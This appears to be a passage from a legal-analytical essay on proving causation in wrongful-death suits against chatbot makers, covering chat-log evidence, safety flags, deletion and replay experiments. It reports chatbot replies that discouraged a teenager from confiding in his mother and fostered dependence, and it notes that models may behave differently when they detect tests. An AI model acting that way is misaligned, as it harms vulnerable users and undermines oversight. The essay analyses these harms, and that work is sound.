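A complete record holds more than the conversation, and each part bears on a different question about specific causation.

| Part of the record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Full text of both sides | Who raised an idea first, and did the user act on a reply or refer back to it? |
| Time of each message | Did the reply come before the change in the user, and how long was there to step in? |
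| Model version | Did the replies or the user change when the company changed the product? |
| System instructions (text the company feeds the model before the user's messages) | Did a design choice produce the reply? |
| Stored memories | Did earlier disclosures shape a later reply? |
| Safety flags and scores | When could the company have detected the danger? |
| Interventions shown | How did this user react to a refusal, a referral or a forced stop? |
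| Deletions | Is a silence real, or did someone remove messages? |

The chatbot's interventions may be the most useful part of the log, because they come closest to showing what the user would have done with a safer chatbot. Suppose a chatbot showed a user a crisis line number on six nights. If he then stopped writing for the night on five of those occasions, a forced stop on the seventh night might well have worked. If he carried on within a minute every time, the company can argue that more referrals would have changed nothing. The record has to show what appeared on the user's screen, since software can flag a message without acting on it.

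Records of a flagged account should include the date and category of the flag. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families in the Tumbler Ridge suits say OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". That label is much better evidence of what the company could have told the police than a note saying only that the account broke the rules.

A user's copy of the conversations may lack the flags and system instructions, so a family needs the company's records too. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that claimants in the coordinated ChatGPT cases will ask for internal safety evaluations, communications about product plans and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Those documents could link a design choice to a type of reply, which one user's conversations can rarely do.

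California's hearsay rules also limit how each side can use the messages. A family can use a user's messages to show what he felt or intended when he wrote them, but generally not to prove that an event he described took place. A defendant in a wrongful death case can use the dead person's statements against the family for that purpose, so OpenAI could offer Adam Raine's message about his mother's silence as evidence that she did not respond. The chatbot's replies raise fewer hearsay problems, because the family offers them to show their effect on the reader, not to prove that they are true.

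### The counts in *Raine*

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) gives more numbers than the other families have. It says OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. If those scores were accurate probabilities, about 100 to 263 of the messages concerned self-harm. Even the lower figure is strong evidence that OpenAI could have detected the danger, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT created it. The total also does not separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's replies.

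The software's accuracy also limits what the scores can show. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* points out that such systems detect statistical patterns in language and do not understand a crisis as a person would. That helps explain how Adam's last photograph could score zero. A jury would also need to know whether OpenAI's system produced the scores at the time or somebody obtained them later by running saved messages through the same tool. Scores produced later would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what information it had at the time.

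The lawyers say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025, and they read the increase as ChatGPT drawing Adam deeper into despair. OpenAI can answer that an illness was getting worse and the log only recorded it.

Adam was also using ChatGPT far more by April. If "a few dozen" chats a day in January means 36 and each chat is one message, he went from about 250 messages a week to about 2,100 a week in April. About 1 percent of his messages were flagged in both months, so most of the rise in flags may reflect heavier use. This weakens the claim that his messages grew darker on average, but not the claim that ChatGPT's design kept him talking. A count of flags also doesn't separate passing thoughts from reports of attempts, and by late March he was reporting attempts.

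The weekly figures show little of how the number of flags changed between the start of December and Adam's death. If the number had climbed steadily from 2.5 to 20 a week over that period, the total would have been about 210, well short of the actual 377. Some weeks must have been far above that line, or the system flagged many messages before December. A jump just after OpenAI revised its rules on 12 February would help the parents, while one that followed some event at home would help OpenAI.

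The lawyers also stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. This six-to-one ratio supports their argument that ChatGPT kept the subject going. But a chatbot usually writes much longer messages than its user, and if ChatGPT wrote six times as many words as Adam, the two mentioned suicide at the same rate per word. The ratio also doesn't show who brought it up, and in the December exchange that the lawyers quote, Adam did. A better measure would be how often each of them turned a conversation about something else towards suicide.

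Counts from chat logs can differ without any of them being wrong, because people count different things. The lawyers found 42 discussions of one method, whereas the Washington Post found 243 mentions of it, according to Particle.news' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Citing ChatGPT Exchanges Before Teen's Suicide*. The newspaper's count of suicide warnings is also lower than OpenAI's count of referrals to help. Experts on both sides would benefit from agreeing on what to count before they start.

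The lawyers say that by March Adam's sessions often ran past 2 a.m., and that 67 percent of his conversations touched on mental health. ChatGPT could have kept him up late, but he had also become a night owl once he could set his own schedule, around the time he started using it for schoolwork, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer. The lawyers also say ChatGPT's memory recorded that he called it his "primary lifeline". If he used those words, they are good evidence of dependence, but someone should find the original message, because a model writes these memories and can paraphrase badly.

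### Turning messages into a timeline

A careful reader starts by putting every relevant message in date order, rather than with the most shocking passages. The reader then adds medical, school, phone and witness records, marks who introduced each idea, and looks for changes in the user's behaviour after particular replies or model updates. The reader searches just as hard for passages that support the opposite conclusion. An invented example is Nadia, a 19-year-old student whose family says a chatbot turned her against her friends.

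| Date | Chat log | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | She writes only about coursework | She misses two seminars |
| 3 February | The company updates the model | |
| 9 February | She mentions a quarrel with a flatmate, and the chatbot suggests the flatmate was never a real friend | The flatmate remembers a minor quarrel |
| 10 February | She repeats the chatbot's phrase | She leaves the flat's group chat |
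| 2 March | The chatbot urges her to see a doctor | She books an appointment the next day |

The entries for 9 and 10 February help Nadia's family because the chatbot introduced the idea, and she adopted its words and acted on them within a day. The missed seminars help the company because they came before the update and before any talk of friends. The company will also cite the good advice on 2 March, but the family can use it too, since it shows that Nadia did what the chatbot suggested.

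One striking sequence in a chat log may be a coincidence, so anyone reading the log has to check all the similar sequences. Suppose the chatbot criticised a user's friends on ten days, and she had less contact with them after three of those days. If contact also fell after 24 of the 80 days without criticism, the rate is 30 percent either way, and there is no sign in the log that criticism mattered. If contact instead fell after eight of the ten days with criticism, her family has a real pattern to show a jury.

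Linking a change in behaviour to a model update requires the same care. Say that Nadia sent her friends 80, 75, 70 and 65 messages in the four weeks before the update. If she sent 60 and 55 in the next two weeks, an existing decline continued. If she sent 35 and 30, something changed around 3 February, and her family would still have to rule out other events that week, such as the start of exams. Ideally, two people would classify the messages separately, without knowing which side had hired them.

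In the Habib case, it is hard to decide who introduced which ideas. Mathias's family alleges that ChatGPT raised existential ideas unprompted. But according to Focal News, the suit dates the change to after Mathias mentioned that he was reading a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. He seems to have raised the subject himself, so the family has to argue that ChatGPT developed it in ways the book did not. An expert could check this by comparing the chats with the book.

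Some evidence lies outside the chat log. KQED reported that Mathias had written "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN" on the back of a painting. "Flourishing" is one of the words his father counted in the chats. If Mathias wrote the inscription after ChatGPT began using the word with him, it suggests that he had come to believe the idea. If he wrote it earlier, OpenAI could argue that he brought the idea to the chatbot. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, so both sides also have a long period of ordinary conversation for comparison.

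Passages that help the defense can appear next to damaging ones. After telling Adam it was wise not to open up to his mother, ChatGPT offered to help him think through "who might be safest" if he ever wanted to talk to someone. It then added that they could keep it between themselves. OpenAI can quote the offer. The Raines' lawyers quote both statements and say that ChatGPT was making itself the gatekeeper to other people. A jury should read the whole exchange, since neither half represents it fairly.

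Reading the log alongside witness evidence can also change what a message appears to mean. Adam's mother told the New York Times that he was looking forward to going back to school. Four days before he died, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to attend the first day and "maybe see if anything changes" before ending his life. She had apparently seen his hope but didn't know about his plan. His message supports the argument that he was still undecided and that something might have changed his mind in the several months that remained.

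### What the log leaves out

Selective quotation is the easiest gap to fix, because the other side can produce the rest of the log. It is harder to recover the parts of the user's life that never appeared in the chats. Adam and his brother went to the gym together almost every night, according to the Oman Observer's reprint, and Adam's grades had improved, but someone who read only ChatGPT's remarks about his brother might conclude that the two had drifted apart. The gym visits and better grades count against the claim that Adam had withdrawn from everybody, although he could still have told his brother nothing.

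A chat log may show little even when a lot was happening in the user's life. The user may have moved to another company's chatbot, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly said she would, or used a temporary chat, which the company is supposed to erase after the session. A timeline should therefore include app downloads and phone use.

Users also write things they do not mean. Austin Gordon, whose death led to another suit against OpenAI, began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly for silly stories, jokes with his girlfriend and test questions, according to 404 Media. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it that he loved it, just to see how it would respond. It answered, "I appreciate you too." An analyst who searched the log for declarations of love would wrongly date his attachment to that day. In 2025, after a break-up, ChatGPT told him he could keep talking to it "no matter what you do". By then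 he was confiding in it about a real loss, but an analyst could tell that exchange from the joke only by its context.

Users can also hide from people what they tell a chatbot. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst. In the autumn of 2024 her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but not how serious it was. After her suicide, they spent hours searching her journals and voice memos before her best friend thought to check her ChatGPT logs, according to her mother's essay, quoted by the AI Incident Database.

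Those logs showed what Sophie had confided to ChatGPT. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told WKBW that the family cannot know whether, without ChatGPT, Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person. A court would need to know that, and even a perfect log could not show it. Friends could help a little by describing whether she had turned to them in earlier difficulties.

### Who gets to see the conversations

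CEPA, a policy research centre, lists obtaining evidence among the main obstacles for claimants in the United States, Britain and the European Union. American claimants can use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but they may have to write a complaint before seeing the chat log.

When Suzanne Adams's estate sued over her killing, the suit said OpenAI had declined to provide the full history of her son's chats, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The estate had to rely on what her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had made public, including videos of the conversations that he posted on YouTube, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit Over ChatGPT's Role in Murder Case*. The public chats contain no talk of killing his mother or himself. The private ones might contain the missing evidence connecting the chats to the killing, or they might show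 that ChatGPT tried to calm him.

The estate's lawyers can contrast this with *Raine*, where OpenAI insisted that only the full chat history gives a fair picture. A company should not be able to argue for the full history in one case and resist producing it in another. But the two requests differ because the Raines asked for their own son's conversations, while Adams's estate asked for somebody else's.

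The federal Stored Communications Act limits when companies can disclose the contents of users' communications. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the Act did not stop Yahoo from giving a dead man's emails to his estate if his personal representatives consented. According to veda.ng, a personal website, the ruling allowed disclosure without requiring it, and a will does not automatically give access to a ChatGPT account. On this reasoning, Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, has a better claim to his chats than his victim's estate does, at least until a judge orders disclosure.

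On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reported that she found a blanket request particularly inappropriate because the press had already made many of the chats public. She also rejected OpenAI's argument under the Stored Communications Act. She set the release for 8 December and allowed narrow redactions, including for tactical advice and guidance on making weapons. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reported that the order removed most of the redactions.

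The order was about what the public can read, but it matters for causation because psychiatrists who work for neither side will be able to check each side's quotations against the rest of the record. It also makes a dead teenager's private messages permanently public.

Police can also hold the evidence. After Mathias Habib died in April 2026, Lebanon's Internal Security Forces began investigating his devices, and his family told reporters that they heard nothing for three months. Investigators can copy a device in a way that makes later tampering easy to detect, which may make the log more reliable. But if the company is deleting data in the meantime, some of the evidence it holds may be lost during a delay that long.

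### Deleted conversations and the penalties for losing them

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless the company has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. If a teenager deletes a conversation on the day he dies and his parents learn about it from the police three months later, the company may already have erased it.

A copyright suit temporarily changed this. In May 2025, in the New York Times' case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase, according to *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI* (Gross, 2026). The duty to keep saving new chats ended that September. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give logs to the newspapers. Because of the preservation order,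 some deleted conversations from mid-2025 may still exist. Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking died in those months, so their families' lawyers have a reason to ask about deleted chats. Mathias's chats took place too late for the order to cover them.

According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the Times and other news organisations asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs. If a judge accepted that OpenAI had concealed these tools, families could ask for similar searches, for example to find how often the same model version gave other users the disputed reply.

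Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence in federal court. It applies if a party had a duty to preserve the evidence for a lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures needed to cure that harm, such as letting both sides tell jurors about the missing chats. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

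When a party destroys evidence, California judges can impose fines, exclude evidence, treat a disputed fact as proved or, in an extreme case, end the suit. If the destruction was deliberate, jurors may also infer that the evidence would have hurt that party. In 2023, a California appeal court ruled on a case in which a school's camera system had automatically erased a video. It held that the duty to preserve evidence begins once a lawsuit is probable or likely.

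Under that test, a company will rarely face a penalty for following its ordinary deletion schedule before anyone complains, but it probably will if it keeps deleting after receiving a lawyer's letter. The disputed cases will fall between these two. For example, a family might argue that OpenAI should expect a lawsuit when an account with hundreds of self-harm flags suddenly becomes inactive. But many people stop using a chatbot for other reasons, and the company usually cannot tell that a user has died. Families should therefore ask the company to preserve everything as soon as they can, even if they have not decided to sue.

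A presumption about lost messages would help a family prove what the chatbot wrote, but it would help less in proving what the user would have done without the chatbot. To win on the second point, the family would also need a judge to extend the burden-shifting rule in *Haft*, the hotel drowning case.

### What a minimum logging duty might contain

Keeping every conversation indefinitely would prevent the loss of evidence but greatly reduce privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, often including other people's. VentureBeat described the criticism OpenAI faced in June 2025 when users discovered that it was keeping chats they had deleted. Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" to protect conversations with chatbots, like those with a lawyer or doctor. Such a privilege would not necessarily stop a bereaved family from seeing a relative's chats, because an estate can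 usually waive it, but it could stop the victims of a shooting from seeing the gunman's.

The risk extends beyond courts. In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies' staff review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Some people who fear that others will read their conversations will stop confiding in a chatbot, including a few whom it might have helped. Limiting the duty to flagged conversations does not remove the problem, because OpenAI's own estimates suggest that the duty would still cover more than a million users a week, and their conversations are among the most sensitive.

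At a minimum, a company could sensibly treat the technical record of a chat differently from its text. For each reply, it could store the time, the model version, a reference number for the system instructions, any flag and its score, and any intervention shown on screen. It would need only one archived copy of each set of instructions. These entries are small and reveal far less than the messages, although a self-harm flag is still private health information. The company could keep them for a few years, since California families generally have two years to sue over a death.

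The company could delete the text on its normal schedule unless it received notice of a death or serious injury, or its software detected a grave and immediate danger. In either case, it would freeze the whole account, including stored memories, and release it only to the user, the estate or a court. Freezing only the flagged messages would be a mistake, because Adam's last photograph would have been lost. If a user deleted a chat before any freeze, the company would honor the deletion but record its date.

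Without a duty to keep chat logs, a company with thorough records is easier to sue than one that keeps very little, which rewards poor record-keeping. Companies can object that such a duty makes them collect evidence against themselves, but good logs also help a defendant whose chatbot responded well.

No law known to be in force in early December 2026 required a record like this for ordinary chatbots. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. Those duties did not yet apply, and most general-purpose chatbots fall outside the high-risk category. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports may help researchers, but they cannot include personal information, so a family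 will not be able to learn from them whether its child saw a referral.

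## What re-running the conversation can show

A chat log records the replies a user received, but a court applying the but-for test must also consider replies the user never received. In *Barnett*, the judge could only imagine a proper examination. With a chatbot, an expert can produce some of the missing replies in a replay, by feeding the recorded conversation to the model again, or to a safer one. This is possible because a language model can answer the same conversation repeatedly.

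*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest thing to a replay published so far. It used 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and had a range of models write new replies to the users' messages. The aim was to compare models, but much of the method would carry over to a lawsuit. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on such a test.

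### A replay in six steps

A fair replay would go roughly as follows.

1. Restore the system the user was talking to, including the exact model version, the system instructions, the stored memories and any software that blocked or rerouted replies.
2. Choose the decision points by a rule, and write the rule down before anyone sees a result. In *Raine*, the rule might cover every message of Adam's that OpenAI's software scored above 50 percent for self-harm, and every message in which he mentioned confiding in somebody.
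3. Give the model the real conversation up to each point and collect many replies, perhaps 100, since a chatbot rarely answers in the same words twice.
4. Do the same with a safer version that the company could have offered at the time.
5. Have clinicians rate all the replies without knowing which version wrote them or which side is paying.
6. Report how often each version's replies were unsafe at each point, with the margin of error and the clinicians' rate of disagreement.

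Without a fixed rule for choosing which points to re-run, lawyers will pick the most shocking replies, and that distorts the result. Moore and colleagues chose their excerpts because they contained harmful behaviour. Of the original replies they scored for delusional behaviour, 86.2 percent showed it, for example by endorsing a false belief. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, yet when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, the figure was 50.3 percent. They had expected a fall. When replies are chosen because they were harmful, new replies at the same points will usually be less harmful.

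A newer model, GPT-5.4, scored 15.6 percent. That is 71 points better than the original transcripts but only 35 points better than the re-run of GPT-4o. An expert should therefore compare a safer model's re-run with another re-run, not with the original transcripts.

The expert should also load the whole conversation. Moore and colleagues mostly used excerpts of up to 20 messages. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

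The clinicians need a definition of "unsafe" that covers more than harmful content. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees assessed an openly available model. The model became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk, which is contrary to good clinical practice. Raters who look only for dangerous advice would miss a chatbot that abruptly stops engaging with a suicidal user. Even with a good definition, clinicians will not always agree. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

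Suppose that Leo, an invented user, died after three months of conversations. An expert collects 100 replies from each version at three decision points, and the clinicians rate these numbers as unsafe:

| Decision point | Version Leo used | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| He first says he feels hopeless | 4 | 3 |
| He considers telling his sister | 62 | 9 |
| He describes a plan | 18 | 15 |

When Leo considers telling his sister, the gap is 53 points, with a margin of error of about 11, which is strong evidence that the earlier version would have answered better. When he describes a plan, the gap is 3 points and the margin is about 10, so the replay is not good evidence that the earlier version would have been safer at that moment.

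### Letting the conversation continue

A replay normally stops after one reply, because Leo's next recorded message responds to what the chatbot actually wrote and may make no sense after a different reply. In a branching simulation, the conversation continues with new messages written for Leo, usually by another language model.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis or depression. They took the first reply that an automated judge scored at 7 or more out of 10 for concerning behaviour, replaced it with a calmer one, and let both versions of the conversation continue. Across 482 such branches, the chatbot's later replies were slightly less concerning after the calmer reply, by about 0.4 points on the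 same scale, and the difference lasted for at least five exchanges.

The experiment helps claimants a little because it suggests that one better reply can make the next few better too. That weakens a company's argument that removing one bad reply would have changed nothing because the chatbot would soon have written another like it. But the experiment measured only what the chatbots wrote. A language model played the users and was instructed to provoke unsafe replies, and Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that these simulated users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients".

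In customer-service tests, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated people were more polite, wordy and cooperative than real ones. The systems under test solved 63.6 percent of real customers' problems but up to 77.8 percent of simulated customers'. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates varied by as much as 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. An unusually cooperative simulated Leo would accept a crisis referral too readily, which would favour his family's case.

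*SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for real ones in evaluating AI assistants. That may well be true for ranking assistants by their average performance, but a court needs to know about one person.

An expert could try to simulate that person. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes simulated users based on individual people's Reddit posts, which reproduced their writing style and concerns quite well. A family has far more of a user's writing than a set of Reddit posts. But a model's ability to imitate how Adam Raine wrote does not show what he would have done after closing the app, which is what his parents' case depends on.

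Some simulations also assume the decline they are supposed to test. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) produced 157,054 exchanges with four models, using scenarios based on reported cases, including that of a 16-year-old American boy whose chats with ChatGPT moved from schoolwork to his feelings. The number of clinical stages in each condition determined the length of each conversation, so the user's decline seems to have been at least partly scripted. Such a test can show how a chatbot responds to someone who is getting worse, but not whether a better chatbot would have prevented the decline.

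Branching simulations are still useful for testing whether a safer chatbot stays safe under pressure. An expert could simulate one Leo who accepts help, one who argues and one who disguises his questions as fiction. If the safer version behaves well with all three, that finding about the chatbot holds no matter which of them the real Leo resembled.

### What each side could prove

Re-running the conversation provides evidence of how a system would have responded. This is relevant to whether the design was defective and whether the proposed alternative was safer, but it is not evidence of how the user would have acted.

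In Leo's case, the earlier version gave a safe reply about his sister 91 times in 100. His family must still prove that such a reply would have saved him. If a safe reply had a 0.6 chance of saving him, the earlier version had a 0.91 × 0.6 chance, or about 0.55, and the family succeeds. If a safe reply had a 0.5 chance, the result is about 0.46 and the family fails. Only evidence about Leo and his sister can help the jury choose between 0.6 and 0.5.

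By the same arithmetic, if the earlier version had replied safely only 45 times in 100, a claim based on that moment alone would fail, even if a safe reply would certainly have saved him. The family would have to rely on several moments together or propose a different alternative.

Families could also use a replay to show that a damaging reply was typical of the product. ChatGPT told Adam that it was wise not to open up to his mother. If GPT-4o gives similar advice in 60 of 100 re-runs, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the reply was rare. If it does so once in 1,000, the company has a better argument that reasonable testing would have missed the problem, although even a reply that rare will occur many times among hundreds of millions of users.

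The Shamblins could use a replay to test whether ChatGPT's tone with Zane became more familiar because the model had changed or because he had begun writing to it in slang. An expert could give his 2025 messages to the 2023 version and his 2023 messages to the 2025 version. If the 2025 version's replies are overfamiliar even when it is given the 2023 messages, the change of model probably explains much of the difference.

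Parties will dispute which version to use as the safer comparison. GPT-4 Turbo came before GPT-4o, so OpenAI could have kept using it. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, it showed delusional behaviour in 32.3 percent of replies, against about 50 percent for GPT-4o, and was less sycophantic. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 13.2 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0 percent in the original transcripts. Part of that gap may come from comparing re-run replies with logged ones. Even so, a family suing over delusions would want GPT-4 Turbo as the comparison, while a family suing over a suicide might not.

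The Raines have a further problem because they want to compare GPT-4o's responses with the refusals that OpenAI required before May 2024. If OpenAI trained its models to refuse, an expert cannot restore that behavior by pasting the old guidelines into GPT-4o's instructions. An older model would follow the earlier rule but would differ from GPT-4o in many other ways. A forced stop is easier to test because the expert can run the log through the company's flagging software and see when a given threshold would have ended the conversation.

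### Sixty risky moments

A low failure rate can be misleading when a crisis lasts for months. Suppose that 5 percent of a chatbot's replies at risky moments are unsafe, and that a user goes through 60 such moments. The chance that all 60 replies are safe is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is therefore:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Over 60 risky moments, a chatbot that replies safely 95 percent of the time would probably give this user at least one unsafe reply, and would give three on average. With a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would still be about 45 percent. Even if 100 sampled replies include no unsafe ones, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent, which would mean an 84 percent chance of at least one unsafe reply over the 60 moments.

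The formula assumes that the replies are independent, meaning that one unsafe reply doesn't make another more or less likely. That is doubtful in a real conversation, because the replies share the same user, memories and history, and the branching experiment suggests that a bad reply makes the next ones worse. Failures would then cluster in some conversations.

Clustering can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that 1 percent of replies at risky moments are unsafe in nine conversations out of ten, and 41 percent are unsafe in the tenth, which has gone badly wrong. The average is still 5 percent, but only about half of all conversations with 60 risky moments would contain an unsafe reply. Those that had gone badly wrong would contain about 25 unsafe replies each.

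Independence is a more reasonable assumption in a replay, because the expert goes back to the real conversation before each new reply. The failure rate will still differ between points in the conversation, so the expert should multiply the chances of a safe reply at each point instead of using one average.

The calculation is most useful for showing what a company should have expected from its own test scores. It adds little on causation, because the log already records whether this user received an unsafe reply, and the jury has to decide how that reply affected him.

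### What companies' tests report

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

Two months later OpenAI reported that its latest models kept "over 95% reliability" in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It is unclear whether that means 95 percent of replies or 95 percent of conversations. The difference matters for a user who goes through 60 risky moments, because a 5 percent failure rate per reply would average three failures over 60 replies.

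OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October version of ChatGPT's default model with the August version. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent in conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on emotional reliance, and from 87.4 to 93.3 percent when users expressed an intention to harm themselves. OpenAI wrote the psychosis and reliance tests after releasing the August version and then ran them on it, which is half of what a replay requires. Families could also cite the speed of the improvement as evidence that a safer design was feasible. But OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly, for the same reason as the original transcripts in *DelusionEval*.

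More recent tests let a simulated user respond to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the percentage of replies that complied with the company's policies in conversations with users designed to be difficult:

| Version | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2 | 97.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6 | 99.2 | 100 |
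| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4 | 99.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3 | 96.3 | 99.9 |

Newer versions are not always safer. On self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 2.4 percent in GPT-5.2 Instant to 8.7 percent in GPT-5.5 Instant, although OpenAI calls the last two versions largely comparable. The test conversations are harder than ordinary ones, so the rates are a poor guide to what a typical user would see, but they may be a better guide for someone in a long crisis.

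OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent in those about harming others. It did not give the starting rates, so the 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, OpenAI reported significant gains in conversations where no single message reveals the danger.

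Anthropic has published a test that resembles a replay more closely. A newer model picks up partway through real conversations that users had with older Claude models about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 percent, and the older Opus 4.1 36 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes similar tests, which typically use very long conversations containing bad replies from earlier models. These tests would make it hard for either company to argue in court that a replay is impractical.

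Anthropic compares its test to steering a ship that is already moving, because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The same happens in a replay when a safer version continues months of conversation with a worse one. The replay shows what would have happened if the company had switched versions that night. If the user had talked to the safer version from the beginning, the conversation might never have reached that point, so a replay probably understates the safer version's advantage.

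Published tests also use much shorter conversations than those in the lawsuits. Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for seven months. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether eight models encourage attachment and dependence, using 800 simulated conversations of at most 12 turns each.

### Restoring the old system

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but in 2026 Moore and colleagues could still test a model of that name through the API, which lets programmers use a model directly. That model may not be the system Adam talked to. The researchers suspect that their re-run scored lower than the original transcripts partly because it lacked ChatGPT's system instructions and memory of other conversations, or because OpenAI had more than one version of GPT-4o.

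*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some through the ordinary ChatGPT interface and some through the API. Behaviour differed greatly between the two, and a second test of the same API model two months later reversed the earlier result. An outside expert who replays a conversation through the API could therefore get an answer that is wrong in either direction.

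Only the company can restore the full system, so a family should ask it early to preserve the model version, the system instructions, the memory and flagging software, and the settings that control how random the model's output is, along with the chat log. The request should also cover the safety summaries that ChatGPT now carries from one conversation to another, since OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. Preserving a model raises fewer privacy concerns than preserving everyone's chats, and one copy would serve every family whose relative used that version. If a company deleted a version after families had sued over it, those families could ask for the same penalties as for a lost chat log.

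A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this awareness among the limits of its alignment tests. Moore and colleagues worry that the false names they inserted to protect users looked out of place and revealed the test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised their audit. In a lawsuit, the expert could use the real names under a confidentiality order, which would remove one clue. If the newer, safer model is still better at detecting tests, the replay will make it look safer than it is.

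A judge would screen the expert as in any other case. Reviewers have examined the method in *DelusionEval*, which should help, but its automated scorer matched human judgements only 77.9 percent of the time, so an expert would do better to have clinicians do the scoring. Under *Sargon*, a California judge could let the expert testify about how often GPT-4o gave unsafe replies but exclude any claim that the replay shows Adam would have lived. A replay would probably be most persuasive if a neutral expert ran it on the company's own computers, under a protocol that both sides had accepted before seeing any replies.
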